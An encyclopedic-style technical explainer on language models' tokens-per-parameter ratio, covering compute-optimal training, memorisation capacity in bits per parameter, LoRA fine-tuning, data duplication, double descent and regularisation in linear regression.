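# Tokens per parameter: when a larger language model generalises better from limited data

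## Parameters, tokens and the ratio between them

A language model's tokens-per-parameter ratio is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it was trained on divided by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The ratio varies widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had fewer than two tokens per parameter, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, had nearly two thousand. The ratio matters because a developer with a given amount of computing can train a large model on less text or a small model on more, and this choice affects the model's quality, its running cost and how much text the developer has to find.

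A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, neural networks that convert the text to lists of numbers and pass these through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies the lists by large tables, and the entries in the tables are the model's parameters. They start out random, and training changes them a little at a time. N is the number of parameters in a model.

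Language models process text as tokens, which are common words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. According to Our World in Data, three English words make about four tokens on average. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their web corpus of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, a similar rate.

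The model is trained to predict the next token. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each of the 50,257 candidates. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. No one has to label the text, because each token is the correct answer to one prediction. This is why tokens can be treated like observations in ordinary statistics.

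### What a lower loss means

The score for this task is the loss. Take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take its natural logarithm, flip the sign, and average over all the tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it), for T tokens

Loss is measured in nats. A model scores 0 if it is certain of the right answer, 0.69 if it gives that answer a probability of one half, and 10.8 if it spreads probability evenly over 50,257 tokens. Validation loss is the same average over text that the developers kept out of training, so a model cannot lower it by memorising the training text.

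A small difference in loss can mean a large difference in the probability a model gives to a passage of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a Stanford study of training on very little text, estimated that one of their methods would level off at a validation loss of 3.43 and another at 3.34. A loss of 3.43 corresponds to a typical probability of 3.2% on the right token, and 3.34 to 3.5%, which is about 9% higher. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so over 100 tokens the better model gives the true text a probability roughly 8,000 (e⁹) times as high.

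Some sources report perplexity instead of loss. *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides by Chang, defines it as the exponential of the loss. The two losses above correspond to perplexities of about 31 and 28, as if the model were choosing among that many equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity both depend on the test text and the tokenizer, so they are comparable only when measured on the same text with the same tokens.

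Developers care about this number because it correlates with other abilities. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's case for tracking it, describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage of next-token prediction, though it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on held-out code. The logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. Loss on code is a different measure from loss on web text, but a gap of 0.09 is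 substantial at either rate.

### Rereading, overfitting and weight decay

An epoch is one full pass over the training corpus. Developers often mix sources at different rates, so a single run can have several epoch counts at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that training went through the 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only 44% of a 410-billion-token scrape of the web. Tokens seen, D, includes every repeat, and for GPT-3 it was 300 billion. Unique tokens, U, counts only distinct text, and was about 240 billion going by the paper's figures. The two counts are close for GPT-3 but differ greatly in runs that reread a small corpus many times.

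Training repeatedly on the same text improves a model's predictions on new text at first, then worsens them. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained small models for many epochs on fixed samples of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Validation loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. The models overfitted because further updates increasingly fitted accidents of the sample that do not recur in new text.

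The usual restraint is weight decay, which multiplies every parameter by a number slightly below one at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the data keep increasing its size. A pattern found in thousands of documents does this constantly, whereas a quirk of one web page does it only when that page is repeated. Brown and colleagues set weight decay to 0.1 for every size of GPT-3, and many later developers copied the value. With a learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks each parameter by one part in ten thousand per step.

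### Why training takes about 6 × N × D operations

Kaplan and colleagues also derived the standard estimate of what training costs, and it is simple enough to follow by counting. Multiplying a list by a table means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products, so each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when a token passes through the network. That forward pass costs 2N operations. A backward pass then works out which way to move each parameter. It has to compute how the loss changes with every parameter and also how it changes with every intermediate value, and each of those jobs takes about as much work as the forward pass, which adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over a whole run:

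C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The estimate ignores the cost of attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another, which Brown and colleagues estimated at less than 10% of the total for the models they examined. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding table, which converts tokens to lists of numbers, from N because the loss followed a cleaner trend without it. Despite these omissions, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the formula.

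The D in the formula counts every token the model sees, including repeats, because a second reading of a page takes as much computation as the first. Since N and D enter only as a product, a fixed amount of computation does not determine the ratio between them. If r is D/N, the formula becomes C = 6rN², so N = √(C/(6r)). At r = 20, the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 could instead have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

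Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, so the compute per token is about 2N operations, regardless of D.

### Three models and their ratios

Tokens per parameter is D divided by N. The table lists this ratio for each model beside the computation given by the formulas above. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) estimated the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation and built Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the middle row, to test that estimate.

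| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens seen (D) | Tokens per parameter | Training operations (6ND) | Operations per token when running (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 350 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 billion |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 16 billion |

The smallest model took the most computation to train, more than twice as much as GPT-3, but costs about a twentieth as much to run. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its smaller models for much longer than the compute-optimal point because they then beat compute-optimal models that cost the same to run. The flagship of the same family has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, a ratio of about 39. Because the ratio varies within the Llama 3 family, it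 describes an individual model rather than a company's method.

GPT-3 was trained on few tokens per parameter for its time. The appendix of Brown and colleagues' paper lists BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model, at 355 million parameters and 250 billion tokens processed, or about 700 per parameter. It puts RoBERTa-Large, Facebook's retrained version, at more than 5,000. GPT-3's developers knew they were using far fewer tokens than was typical, and were following Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised using extra computation mostly to make models larger.

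Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters, the active parameters, for any one token. Their ratio therefore depends on which parameters one counts. The research group Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, at 22 tokens per parameter counting all 671 billion parameters, and at 400 counting only the 37 billion active ones. For Kimi K2, another Chinese model, the figures are 15.5 and 484. Active parameters are the right count for computation, since idle ones take part in no multiplications. The total seems the better guide to how much a model could store.

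The other complication is the choice between D and U. The largest model in the experiments of Kim and colleagues had 1.4 billion parameters and a corpus of 200 million tokens, or seven parameters for every token. But their best run at that size went over the corpus eight times, so the model was trained on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. That is slightly more than one token per parameter, not so far from GPT-3's ratio. The ratio based on unique text reflects how much there was to learn from, while the ratio that counts repeats reflects how much computing went into training. A claim about tokens per parameter that does not specify which count it uses can be off by a factor of eight or more.

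### Why the small ratios are surprising

Old statistical advice is to have much more data than parameters. A straight line has two parameters, so two data points determine it exactly, and no further data remain to average out their measurement errors. A common rule of thumb asks for at least ten observations per fitted parameter. If each token is an observation, GPT-3 fell well short of that, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model trained on 270 billion tokens, had about half a token per parameter. Yet GPT-3 generalised. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of it on the same 300 billion tokens, from 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest to 1.7 for the largest, and the gap between training and validation loss grew only minimally with size. This is a weaker test than it appears, because the models saw most of the text no more than once, and a model gains little from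 memorising text it never sees again. The experiments of Kim and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the old advice. Their models trained on the same 200 million tokens 8 or 16 times, and once weight decay was raised far above the usual 0.1, validation loss fell with every increase in size, up to seven parameters per token.

The best ratio depends on what is scarce. A developer short of training computation holds 6ND fixed and looks for the split between N and D that gives the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rightly stresses that the ratio of twenty is optimal only for a fixed training budget of this kind. A company that expects to run a model billions of times worries about serving cost instead, so it keeps N small and trains on more text, and ratios as high as 2,000 are current practice. When text is scarce, U is fixed, and the developer can enlarge the model and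 reread the corpus for as long as validation loss keeps improving, which may put the best ratio of unique tokens to parameters far below one. The best ratio under one of these constraints is therefore no evidence against a different ratio under another. The shortage of text has been studied least but may come to matter most, because by the estimates that Kim and colleagues cite, the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining quadruples annually.

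## Three meanings of "overparameterised"

The largest model in Kim and colleagues' experiments had seven parameters for every distinct token in its corpus. Most researchers would call it overparameterised, but they could mean quite different things by the word.

In statistics, an overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, which for a language model means that it could store the whole training text. The smallest size at which it could do so is the interpolation threshold. Error on new data sometimes peaks around this threshold and then falls again as models get larger, a pattern called double descent. In research on scaling laws, the word usually describes a model larger than the compute-optimal size for its data, meaning that a smaller model trained on more text would have reached a lower loss with the same computation. Other writers call a model overparameterised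 when it overfits, meaning that a smaller model trained on the same text would have a lower validation loss.

GPT-3 was overparameterised in one of these senses but not another. At the compute-optimal ratio of twenty tokens per parameter, its 300 billion training tokens would suit a model of 15 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, almost twelve times as many. Yet validation loss fell with each increase in size across the eight GPT-3 models, so a smaller model would not have predicted new text better. Whether GPT-3 could have stored its training text is a close call that takes some arithmetic to settle.

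Whether the Stanford model was too large to generalise well depended on the training recipe. It had 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the 10 million that the rule of twenty recommends for its 200 million training tokens. With the usual weight decay it did worse than a model of 600 million parameters, and it beat every smaller model only with the heavier decay, which was 3.2 at this size. The change of recipe altered neither the parameter count nor the text, so the model was still just as able to store its corpus and just as far above the compute-optimal size. The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore cannot by itself establish that a model is too large to generalise well, because that also depends on the training method.

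### How many bits a parameter can hold

Whether a model could store its training text depends on how much information one parameter can hold, which two groups have measured in very different ways.

A model that predicts a training sentence well may have stored the sentence, or it may simply have learned English. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, removed the ambiguity by training on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, reused the method, and their version is easy to follow. Each training sequence consists of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One such token carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, so a sequence carries 704. If the trained model gives the sequence probability p, the number of bits it has memorised is

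m = max(0, 704 + log₂ p)

A model that guesses evenly gives p = 2⁻⁷⁰⁴ and scores m = 0, while a model that is certain of the whole sequence scores 704. The experimenters add up m over the training set, then repeat the run with larger sets until the total stops rising. The total at that plateau is the memorisation capacity. In one test, a model with 197,000 trainable parameters stored 620,000 bits of a 1.4-million-bit training set, and only 653,000 bits of a 5.8-million-bit set. Random sequences that the model had never seen scored below 0.25 bits each, so the stored bits were about the training set.

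Morris and colleagues estimate the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 3.83 when the parameters are 32-bit numbers. Tan and colleagues got a similar figure, 3.95 ± 0.16 bits per parameter, from a 2.2-million-parameter model trained in 32-bit precision.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model stores about facts instead of random strings. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each random attributes such as a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and turned these into short English biographies using randomly chosen sentence templates. Because the attributes are random, their information content can be calculated. It is about 47.6 bits per person, plus a few for the name, or roughly 516 million bits for ten million people. They then measured the loss only on the words that state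 a fact, ignoring filler such as "received mentorship and guidance". From that loss, they calculated the least information the model must hold.

The answer was about 2 bits per parameter, across networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters with various depths and widths. No network exceeded 2.3. Whenever the facts came to 1.8 bits per parameter or less, the network learned nearly all of them, so 290 million parameters would be enough for the ten million biographies. But this took 1,000 exposures to each fact, each in a separate biography and usually in different words. With 100 exposures, the answer fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

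Some of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from differences in what was counted. The biography models had to learn English sentences as well as facts, but only the facts were counted. Allen-Zhu and Li also required the facts to be usable, checking that the models could answer questions about them after fine-tuning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they know, treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits.

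That range does not always hold. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained very small transformers, with two layers and one attention head, to attach random labels to short inputs, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), the older figures hold for particular dataset sizes and do not establish how capacity scales. In its experiments, the minimum width a transformer needed to memorise a dataset perfectly grew only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. If the number of bits per parameter were constant, the width at a fixed depth would grow roughly with the square root of the dataset's size.

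Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference to capacity, though rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Their mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for any one token, yet an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much. This supports counting total rather than active parameters when estimating how much a model can store.

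### Could the model store its training text?

The loss supplies the other half of the estimate. A model with a loss of L nats needs L/0.693 bits on average to encode each new token, and to reproduce the text perfectly it would have to store those bits. So it could hold a corpus of U unique tokens if

bits per parameter × N ≥ U × L / 0.693

For GPT-3 and Chinchilla, the table below uses an assumed loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, slightly above the 1.89 to 1.96 nats that Kim and colleagues extrapolate for web text with unlimited data. For their 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on only 200 million tokens, the curve they fitted gives 3.47 nats (5 bits). With so little data, a model learns less about language in general, so each token is harder to predict and leaves more information to store.

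| Model | Unique tokens | Information in the text | Capacity at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter | Capacity ÷ information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 4.0 trillion bits | 140 to 252 billion bits | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 240 billion | 690 billion bits | 350 to 630 billion bits | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Stanford model, 1.4 billion parameters | 200 million | 1.0 billion bits | 2.8 to 5.0 billion bits | 2.8 to 5.0 |

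At a loss of 2 nats, a model has just enough capacity to store its corpus at between 0.7 and 1.25 unique tokens per parameter. GPT-3, at 1.4, fell just short of that capacity, and Chinchilla, at 20, fell far short. A model with between about one and twenty tokens per parameter is therefore larger than the compute-optimal size but still too small to memorise its corpus. Much of the confusion over "overparameterised" arises because people apply the word to models in this range and then wonder why they do not overfit.

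The table assumes round numbers for the losses of the two larger models, and GPT-3's position is sensitive to them. With a loss of 1.8 nats and a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 would just cross the threshold, but with a loss of 2.5 nats it would reach only 40 to 73%. The table also treats all 1.4 trillion of Chinchilla's tokens as distinct. If half were repeats, its share would double but still be small. The capacity figures come from much smaller networks than GPT-3, and nobody has checked them at 175 billion parameters.

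The calculation also overstates how much of their training text the models store, because it reserves no capacity for grammar, arithmetic or anything else that is useful on new text, and it assumes enough training to fill the parameters. GPT-3 was trained on most of its corpus no more than once, so it must have stored far less than half of it.

A model that could store its data does not necessarily do so. Song and Ye also trained their small transformers on half of all possible divisions modulo a prime number, then tested them on the other half. Several networks had more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers, yet they got the unseen divisions right as soon as they got the training ones right. Only larger networks consistently memorised first and generalised later.

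### Fine-tuning a large model on a million tokens

Suppose a developer trains Llama 3 8B further on a million tokens of customer correspondence. The model has 8,000 parameters for each of those tokens. Under the rule of twenty tokens per parameter, the right size for a million tokens is 50,000 parameters, but a model that small would be useless.

The token count should include Meta's pretraining data as well as the new text. The ratio is then still about 1,900 tokens per parameter, and the starting weights already contain most of what the model needs to predict a letter from a customer. Little remains to be learned, and researchers have measured how little by limiting the number of parameters that may change.

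The usual way to do this is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scale. Training changes only B and A, which together form an adapter. The rank is their shared inner dimension, and a higher rank means more trainable parameters.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, training for one epoch on instruction and reasoning datasets. High-rank adapters followed almost the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters also did so at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on the rank, as expected if they were running out of capacity.

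The storage estimate works well here if it compares the adapter's capacity with the number of bits needed to memorise the data. The total loss over the first epoch, with each token scored before the model has trained on it, is an upper bound on that number. Thinking Machines Lab puts this loss at around 1 bit per token for language model datasets, so memorising a million tokens takes at most about a million bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the model's total. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could store 6 million bits, about six times what a million tokens require.

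Tan and colleagues tested the 2-bit assumption and found it about right. Adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on their small model, and rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 on versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The number of parameters alone did not determine how much each one stored, since an adapter with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter on the feed-forward layers and one of the same size stored 2.03 on the attention layers.

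They also attached the same adapter to a network with random frozen weights. Once they let the adapter rescale that network's outputs, it stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on a pretrained network. So pretraining does not increase an adapter's capacity. It helps because the pretrained network can already predict much of real text, which leaves the adapter fewer bits to store.

Some tasks require almost no new information. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure this information in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Their method adds up the bits needed to encode each training label with the model as it stands at that point in training,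 then subtracts the bits needed to encode all the labels with the final model. Random labels score near zero, so the measure counts information that carries over to new examples and leaves out what is memorised. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to several families of models and reports that bringing out a skill the model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one.

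Full fine-tuning can overwrite what the pretrained weights store, while LoRA keeps those weights frozen. This matters for a model with thousands of tokens per parameter, because its storage is probably already full. Llama 3 8B could hold 16 to 29 billion bits, and its training text contained about 43 trillion. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with a 6-million-parameter model that the researchers pretrained for varying lengths of time and then fine-tuned. The longer the pretraining, the more the model forgot when it learned the new text. An 8-billion-parameter model may therefore have to forget something to learn a million tokens, even if it has thousands of times the capacity needed to store them.

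### A corpus full of duplicates

Suppose a corpus of a billion tokens is really 10 million tokens copied 100 times. A model with 100 million parameters would seem to have ten tokens per parameter. At 2.9 bits per token, the corpus would hold 2.9 billion bits, at least eight times what the model could store. But the distinct text holds only 50 million bits, even at 5 bits per token, and the model could store that four to seven times over. Someone using the total token count would expect no memorisation and would probably be surprised by the overfitting.

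Exact copies are easy to remove, but web text also contains near-copies, such as syndicated articles, licence texts and pages built from one template, and U counts all their tokens as new. The first-epoch loss handles these better, because a passage much like one the model has already learned has a low loss and adds little to the total.

The sum still overstates the information somewhat, because a model rarely learns a passage from one exposure. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit identifiers, worth 26.4 bits each, in a fine-tuning set and trained on it for three epochs. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. Duplicates therefore make a model much more likely to memorise what they contain, although they carry little new information.

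Paraphrases have a similar effect. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write each invented biography in 40 different versions, which multiplied the text by 40 without adding facts. Models trained on this text for the same number of exposures still stored close to 2 bits of fact per parameter, so the larger corpus did not need a larger model. Varied wording was, if anything, slightly better than one fixed biography per person. They attribute this to models wasting capacity on memorising sentence structure when the wording is fixed.

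Useless text in the training data reduces a model's capacity for useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, and showed the model each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. When they put a special token at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, capacity fell only by a factor of 2.

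## Why a model that could memorise its data can still generalise

By the estimates above, the Stanford model could have stored its whole corpus about three to five times over. Traditional statistics predicts that such a model will do badly on new text, because it can learn the random quirks of its training sample. That prediction is right for only some models. Much depends on which of the many possible exact fits the training procedure produces. Linear regression is enough to explain why, and every step of it can be calculated.

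### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Suppose a researcher could draw many training sets from the same source and fit the same kind of model to each. The fitted models would differ, because every sample has its own accidents. At a given new input, the bias is the gap between the average of their predictions and the best possible prediction. The variance is the spread of the predictions around their average. For squared error the parts add up exactly:

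expected error = bias² + variance + noise

The noise is whatever part of the answer no model could predict.

A straight line fitted to ten points from a curve has high bias, because a line can't follow a curve, and low variance, because ten points determine its two coefficients fairly well. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, so it passes through all ten points, but it can swing wildly between them. Its bias is low and its variance is high. As models grow, the error on new data therefore falls and then rises, in a U-shaped curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's conclusion from this curve that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

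### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues kept enlarging their models past the point where the textbook U-shaped error curve ends. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, keeping the first layer random and fixed and training only the weights of the second. They repeated this with more and more features (units in the first layer). Error on new images followed the usual U, then climbed steeply as the number of features approached 10,000, one per image. At that point the network fitted every training image but could not classify new ones. With more features, the error fell again and ended up below the bottom of the U. The limiting model with infinitely many features had lower error than every finite one.

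Belkin and colleagues found the same error curve in a network in which training adjusted both layers. It had ten outputs and was trained on 4,000 images, so an exact fit should take about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units, and the error peaked there. Random forests, which average many decision trees and are not neural networks, behaved the same way. Their error fell a second time once single trees could fit all the data and more of them were averaged. The researchers suggest that earlier statisticians missed the pattern because they worked with small fixed sets of features, or used smoothing that hides the peak.

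Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the effect in larger networks. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, at many widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly mislabelling 15% of the training images. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak around the width at which the network could just fit its training set, and then fell again. Without the added label errors, the peak flattened into a plateau on CIFAR-10 but remained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on translation.

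Nakkiran and colleagues trained six-layer transformers of many sizes to translate German into English, once on 4,000 samples and once on 18,000. Loss was generally lower with the larger set, but the loss peaked at a larger model size, so some models did worse with 4.5 times as much data. These models could easily fit 4,000 samples but could only just fit 18,000.

Nakkiran and colleagues defined a training procedure's *effective model complexity* as the largest number of samples on which it still reaches near-zero training error. Test error should peak where this number matches the size of the training set. Longer training raises a given network's effective complexity, so they expected a peak over training time as well as over model size. They found one in image classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels. As training went on, test error in a large network fell, rose and fell again,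 while in a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. They call the hypothesis informal because they have no principled way to choose the cut-off for "near zero", for which they used 10%.

The peak is also easy to avoid. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, attributes it to training without early stopping or regularisation (weight decay and other restraints on overfitting). With training stopped at the best moment, Nakkiran and colleagues found one setting where there was still a peak over model size, and none where extra data still hurt.

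### Why error peaks at the threshold

A regression with a single data point shows both effects. Let the input be x, the true coefficient b and the noise e, so the observed target is y = bx + e. With one parameter, the exact fit is y/x, which equals b + e/x. If x is 0.01, the fit magnifies the noise a hundredfold. This model is at the threshold, where only one solution passes through the data, and that solution has to fit the noise however badly placed the data are.

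With 100 features, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the single point exactly. The shortest one, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, is the input vector multiplied by y and divided by the input's squared length. That squared length is a sum of 100 terms and is almost never close to zero, so although the fit passes exactly through the noisy point, it adds only about 1% of the noise variance to predictions on new inputs. However, a single point gives information about only one direction out of 100, so on average the fit recovers only 1% of the signal.

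Ordinary gradient descent finds this shortest fit without any instruction to do so. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the short proof. Start with all coefficients at zero. Each update adds some multiple of the training inputs, so the coefficients never move in a direction that no training input contains. Among all exact fits, the shortest is the only one with nothing in those directions. (One of the paper's writers, Trevor Hastie, also co-wrote the textbook with the warning about zero training error.)

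For larger problems, let n be the number of samples, p the number of parameters and q = p/n, the parameters per sample. This is tokens per parameter turned upside down. Let S be the sum of the squared true coefficients and σ² the variance of the noise. Hastie and colleagues consider features that are independent of each other and equally variable, with n and p both large. Leaving out the noise in the new data itself, the error of the shortest fit on new data is

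for q < 1: σ² × q/(1 − q)

for q > 1: S × (1 − 1/q) + σ²/(q − 1)

Below the threshold, the model has no bias, so all its error is variance. Above it, the S term is bias from signal the model missed, and the σ² term is variance from noise it fitted. The table uses S = 5 and σ² = 1, so always predicting zero would give an error of 5.

| Parameters per sample (q) | Samples for a 1,000-parameter model | Bias term | Variance term | Error on new data |
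|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 909 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

The error grows without limit as q approaches 1 from either side. Reading up the table shows the translation result on a small scale, since raising the data for a 1,000-parameter model from 100 samples to 909 more than doubles its error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) is about this effect.

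*Deep Double Descent* (2019), a Windows on Theory blog post about work by Nakkiran and colleagues, plots an example of this. A polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, still passes through every training point but now follows the true curve closely. Belkin and colleagues measured the shrinking coefficients by fitting ten points with a sum of randomly placed bent lines. The length of the coefficient vector, scaled for the number of lines, was about 695 with 40 lines and 159 with 4,000, and the larger fit was visibly smoother.

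### Extra capacity needs structure in the data

In the last row of the table, at ten parameters per sample, the variance is close to zero, but the error is 4.61, barely better than the 5 that comes from always predicting zero. As q grows further, the error approaches 5. The model fits its training data perfectly but learns almost nothing about the signal, because n samples cover only n of the p directions in which the signal might lie.

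An intermediate size doesn't help much either. With these numbers, the best size above the threshold is about 1.8 parameters per sample, where the error is 3.47, compared with 0.11 at 0.1 parameters per sample. If the signal is no stronger than the noise (S ≤ σ²), no model above the threshold beats predicting zero. So the second descent is not by itself a reason to prefer large models, and in this setting the textbook advice to keep many samples per parameter is right.

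This no longer holds when the data have structure. Hastie and colleagues analyse a case in which the target depends on a few hidden variables, 20 in their simulations, and every observed feature is a noisy reading of them. Each new feature adds evidence about the same few variables, and the noise averages out across features. Above the threshold, the error falls with every added feature and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many. The signal also lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most, which shortest fits recover best.

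When a small model lacks some of the relevant features, adding features reduces bias as well as variance, and the best size can lie beyond the threshold. In the case Hastie and colleagues analyse, later features carry less and less signal, and the error eventually rises again.

Statisticians outside machine learning have reached a compatible view. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, survey two decades of work on problems with at least as many features as samples. They conclude that dimension is rarely the fundamental obstacle, and that structure such as sparsity makes learning possible. Text plausibly has such structure, since grammar, common facts and habits of style recur across millions of documents. If so, a large language model is more like the case with 20 hidden variables than the table.

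### How a well-chosen penalty removes the peak

The table describes regression with no regularisation. Ridge regression, the linear counterpart of weight decay, minimises the average squared error plus a penalty λ times the sum of squared coefficients. For unstructured features the best penalty is λ = qσ²/S, and the error on new data becomes

σ² × [√((1 − q + λ)² + 4qλ) − (1 − q + λ)] / (2λ)

With the tuned penalty, the errors at the four ratios in the table are 0.74, 1.59, 1.98 and 4.59, compared with 1, 9, 10.45 and 4.61 for the exact fit. The peak disappears, and adding samples to the 1,000-parameter model now lowers its error at every step. The tuned penalty has a lower error than the exact fit at every ratio, though the gain is tiny at ten parameters per sample.

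Nakkiran, Venkat, Kakade and Ma proved a general version in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2021). For regression on unstructured inputs with the best ridge penalty, error never rises as the sample grows, or as the model grows by using more of a fixed set of inputs. They also found experimentally that tuned penalties reduce the peak in error in neural networks. Kim and colleagues cite this line of theory to explain why their loss fell steadily with model size once they had tuned weight decay.

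The formula for λ makes the best penalty proportional to the number of parameters per sample, so it is twenty times as large at q = 10 as at q = 0.5. A developer who keeps the same penalty while enlarging a model on fixed data will under-regularise it more at each step, and may wrongly conclude that the larger model is too large. The proportionality holds for unstructured features, but when a few hidden variables underlie many features, Hastie and colleagues find that the best penalty shrinks to zero at large model sizes.

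### Benign overfitting

With a penalty of zero, the best model fits the noise exactly. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows that this does little harm only if the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and very weakly in many others, with far more weak directions than samples. The fit can then store the noise in the weak directions, which hardly affect predictions on new inputs.

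Let k be the number of strong directions. The variances of the remaining, weak directions give an effective rank:

R = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

If the weak directions are all equal, R is simply how many there are. Up to a constant factor, the noise then adds this much to the error on new data:

σ² × (k/n + n/R)

Consider a case with 1,000 samples, 10 directions with variance 1, and a million directions with variance 0.00001. The extra test error from fitting noise is 10/1,000 plus 1,000/1,000,000, or about 1% of the noise variance, even though the model fits every noisy label. If the same total weak variance is spread over only 2,000 directions, the formula gives 51%.

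The example also shows why the weak directions are useful. Finding the shortest exact fit involves inverting a table of inner products between training inputs. The million weak directions add about 10 to each diagonal entry (a million times 0.00001) and only about 0.01 to the others. Ridge regression also adds a constant to the diagonal, so the exact fit behaves almost like a ridge fit with a modest penalty and shrinks the real signal by about 1%.

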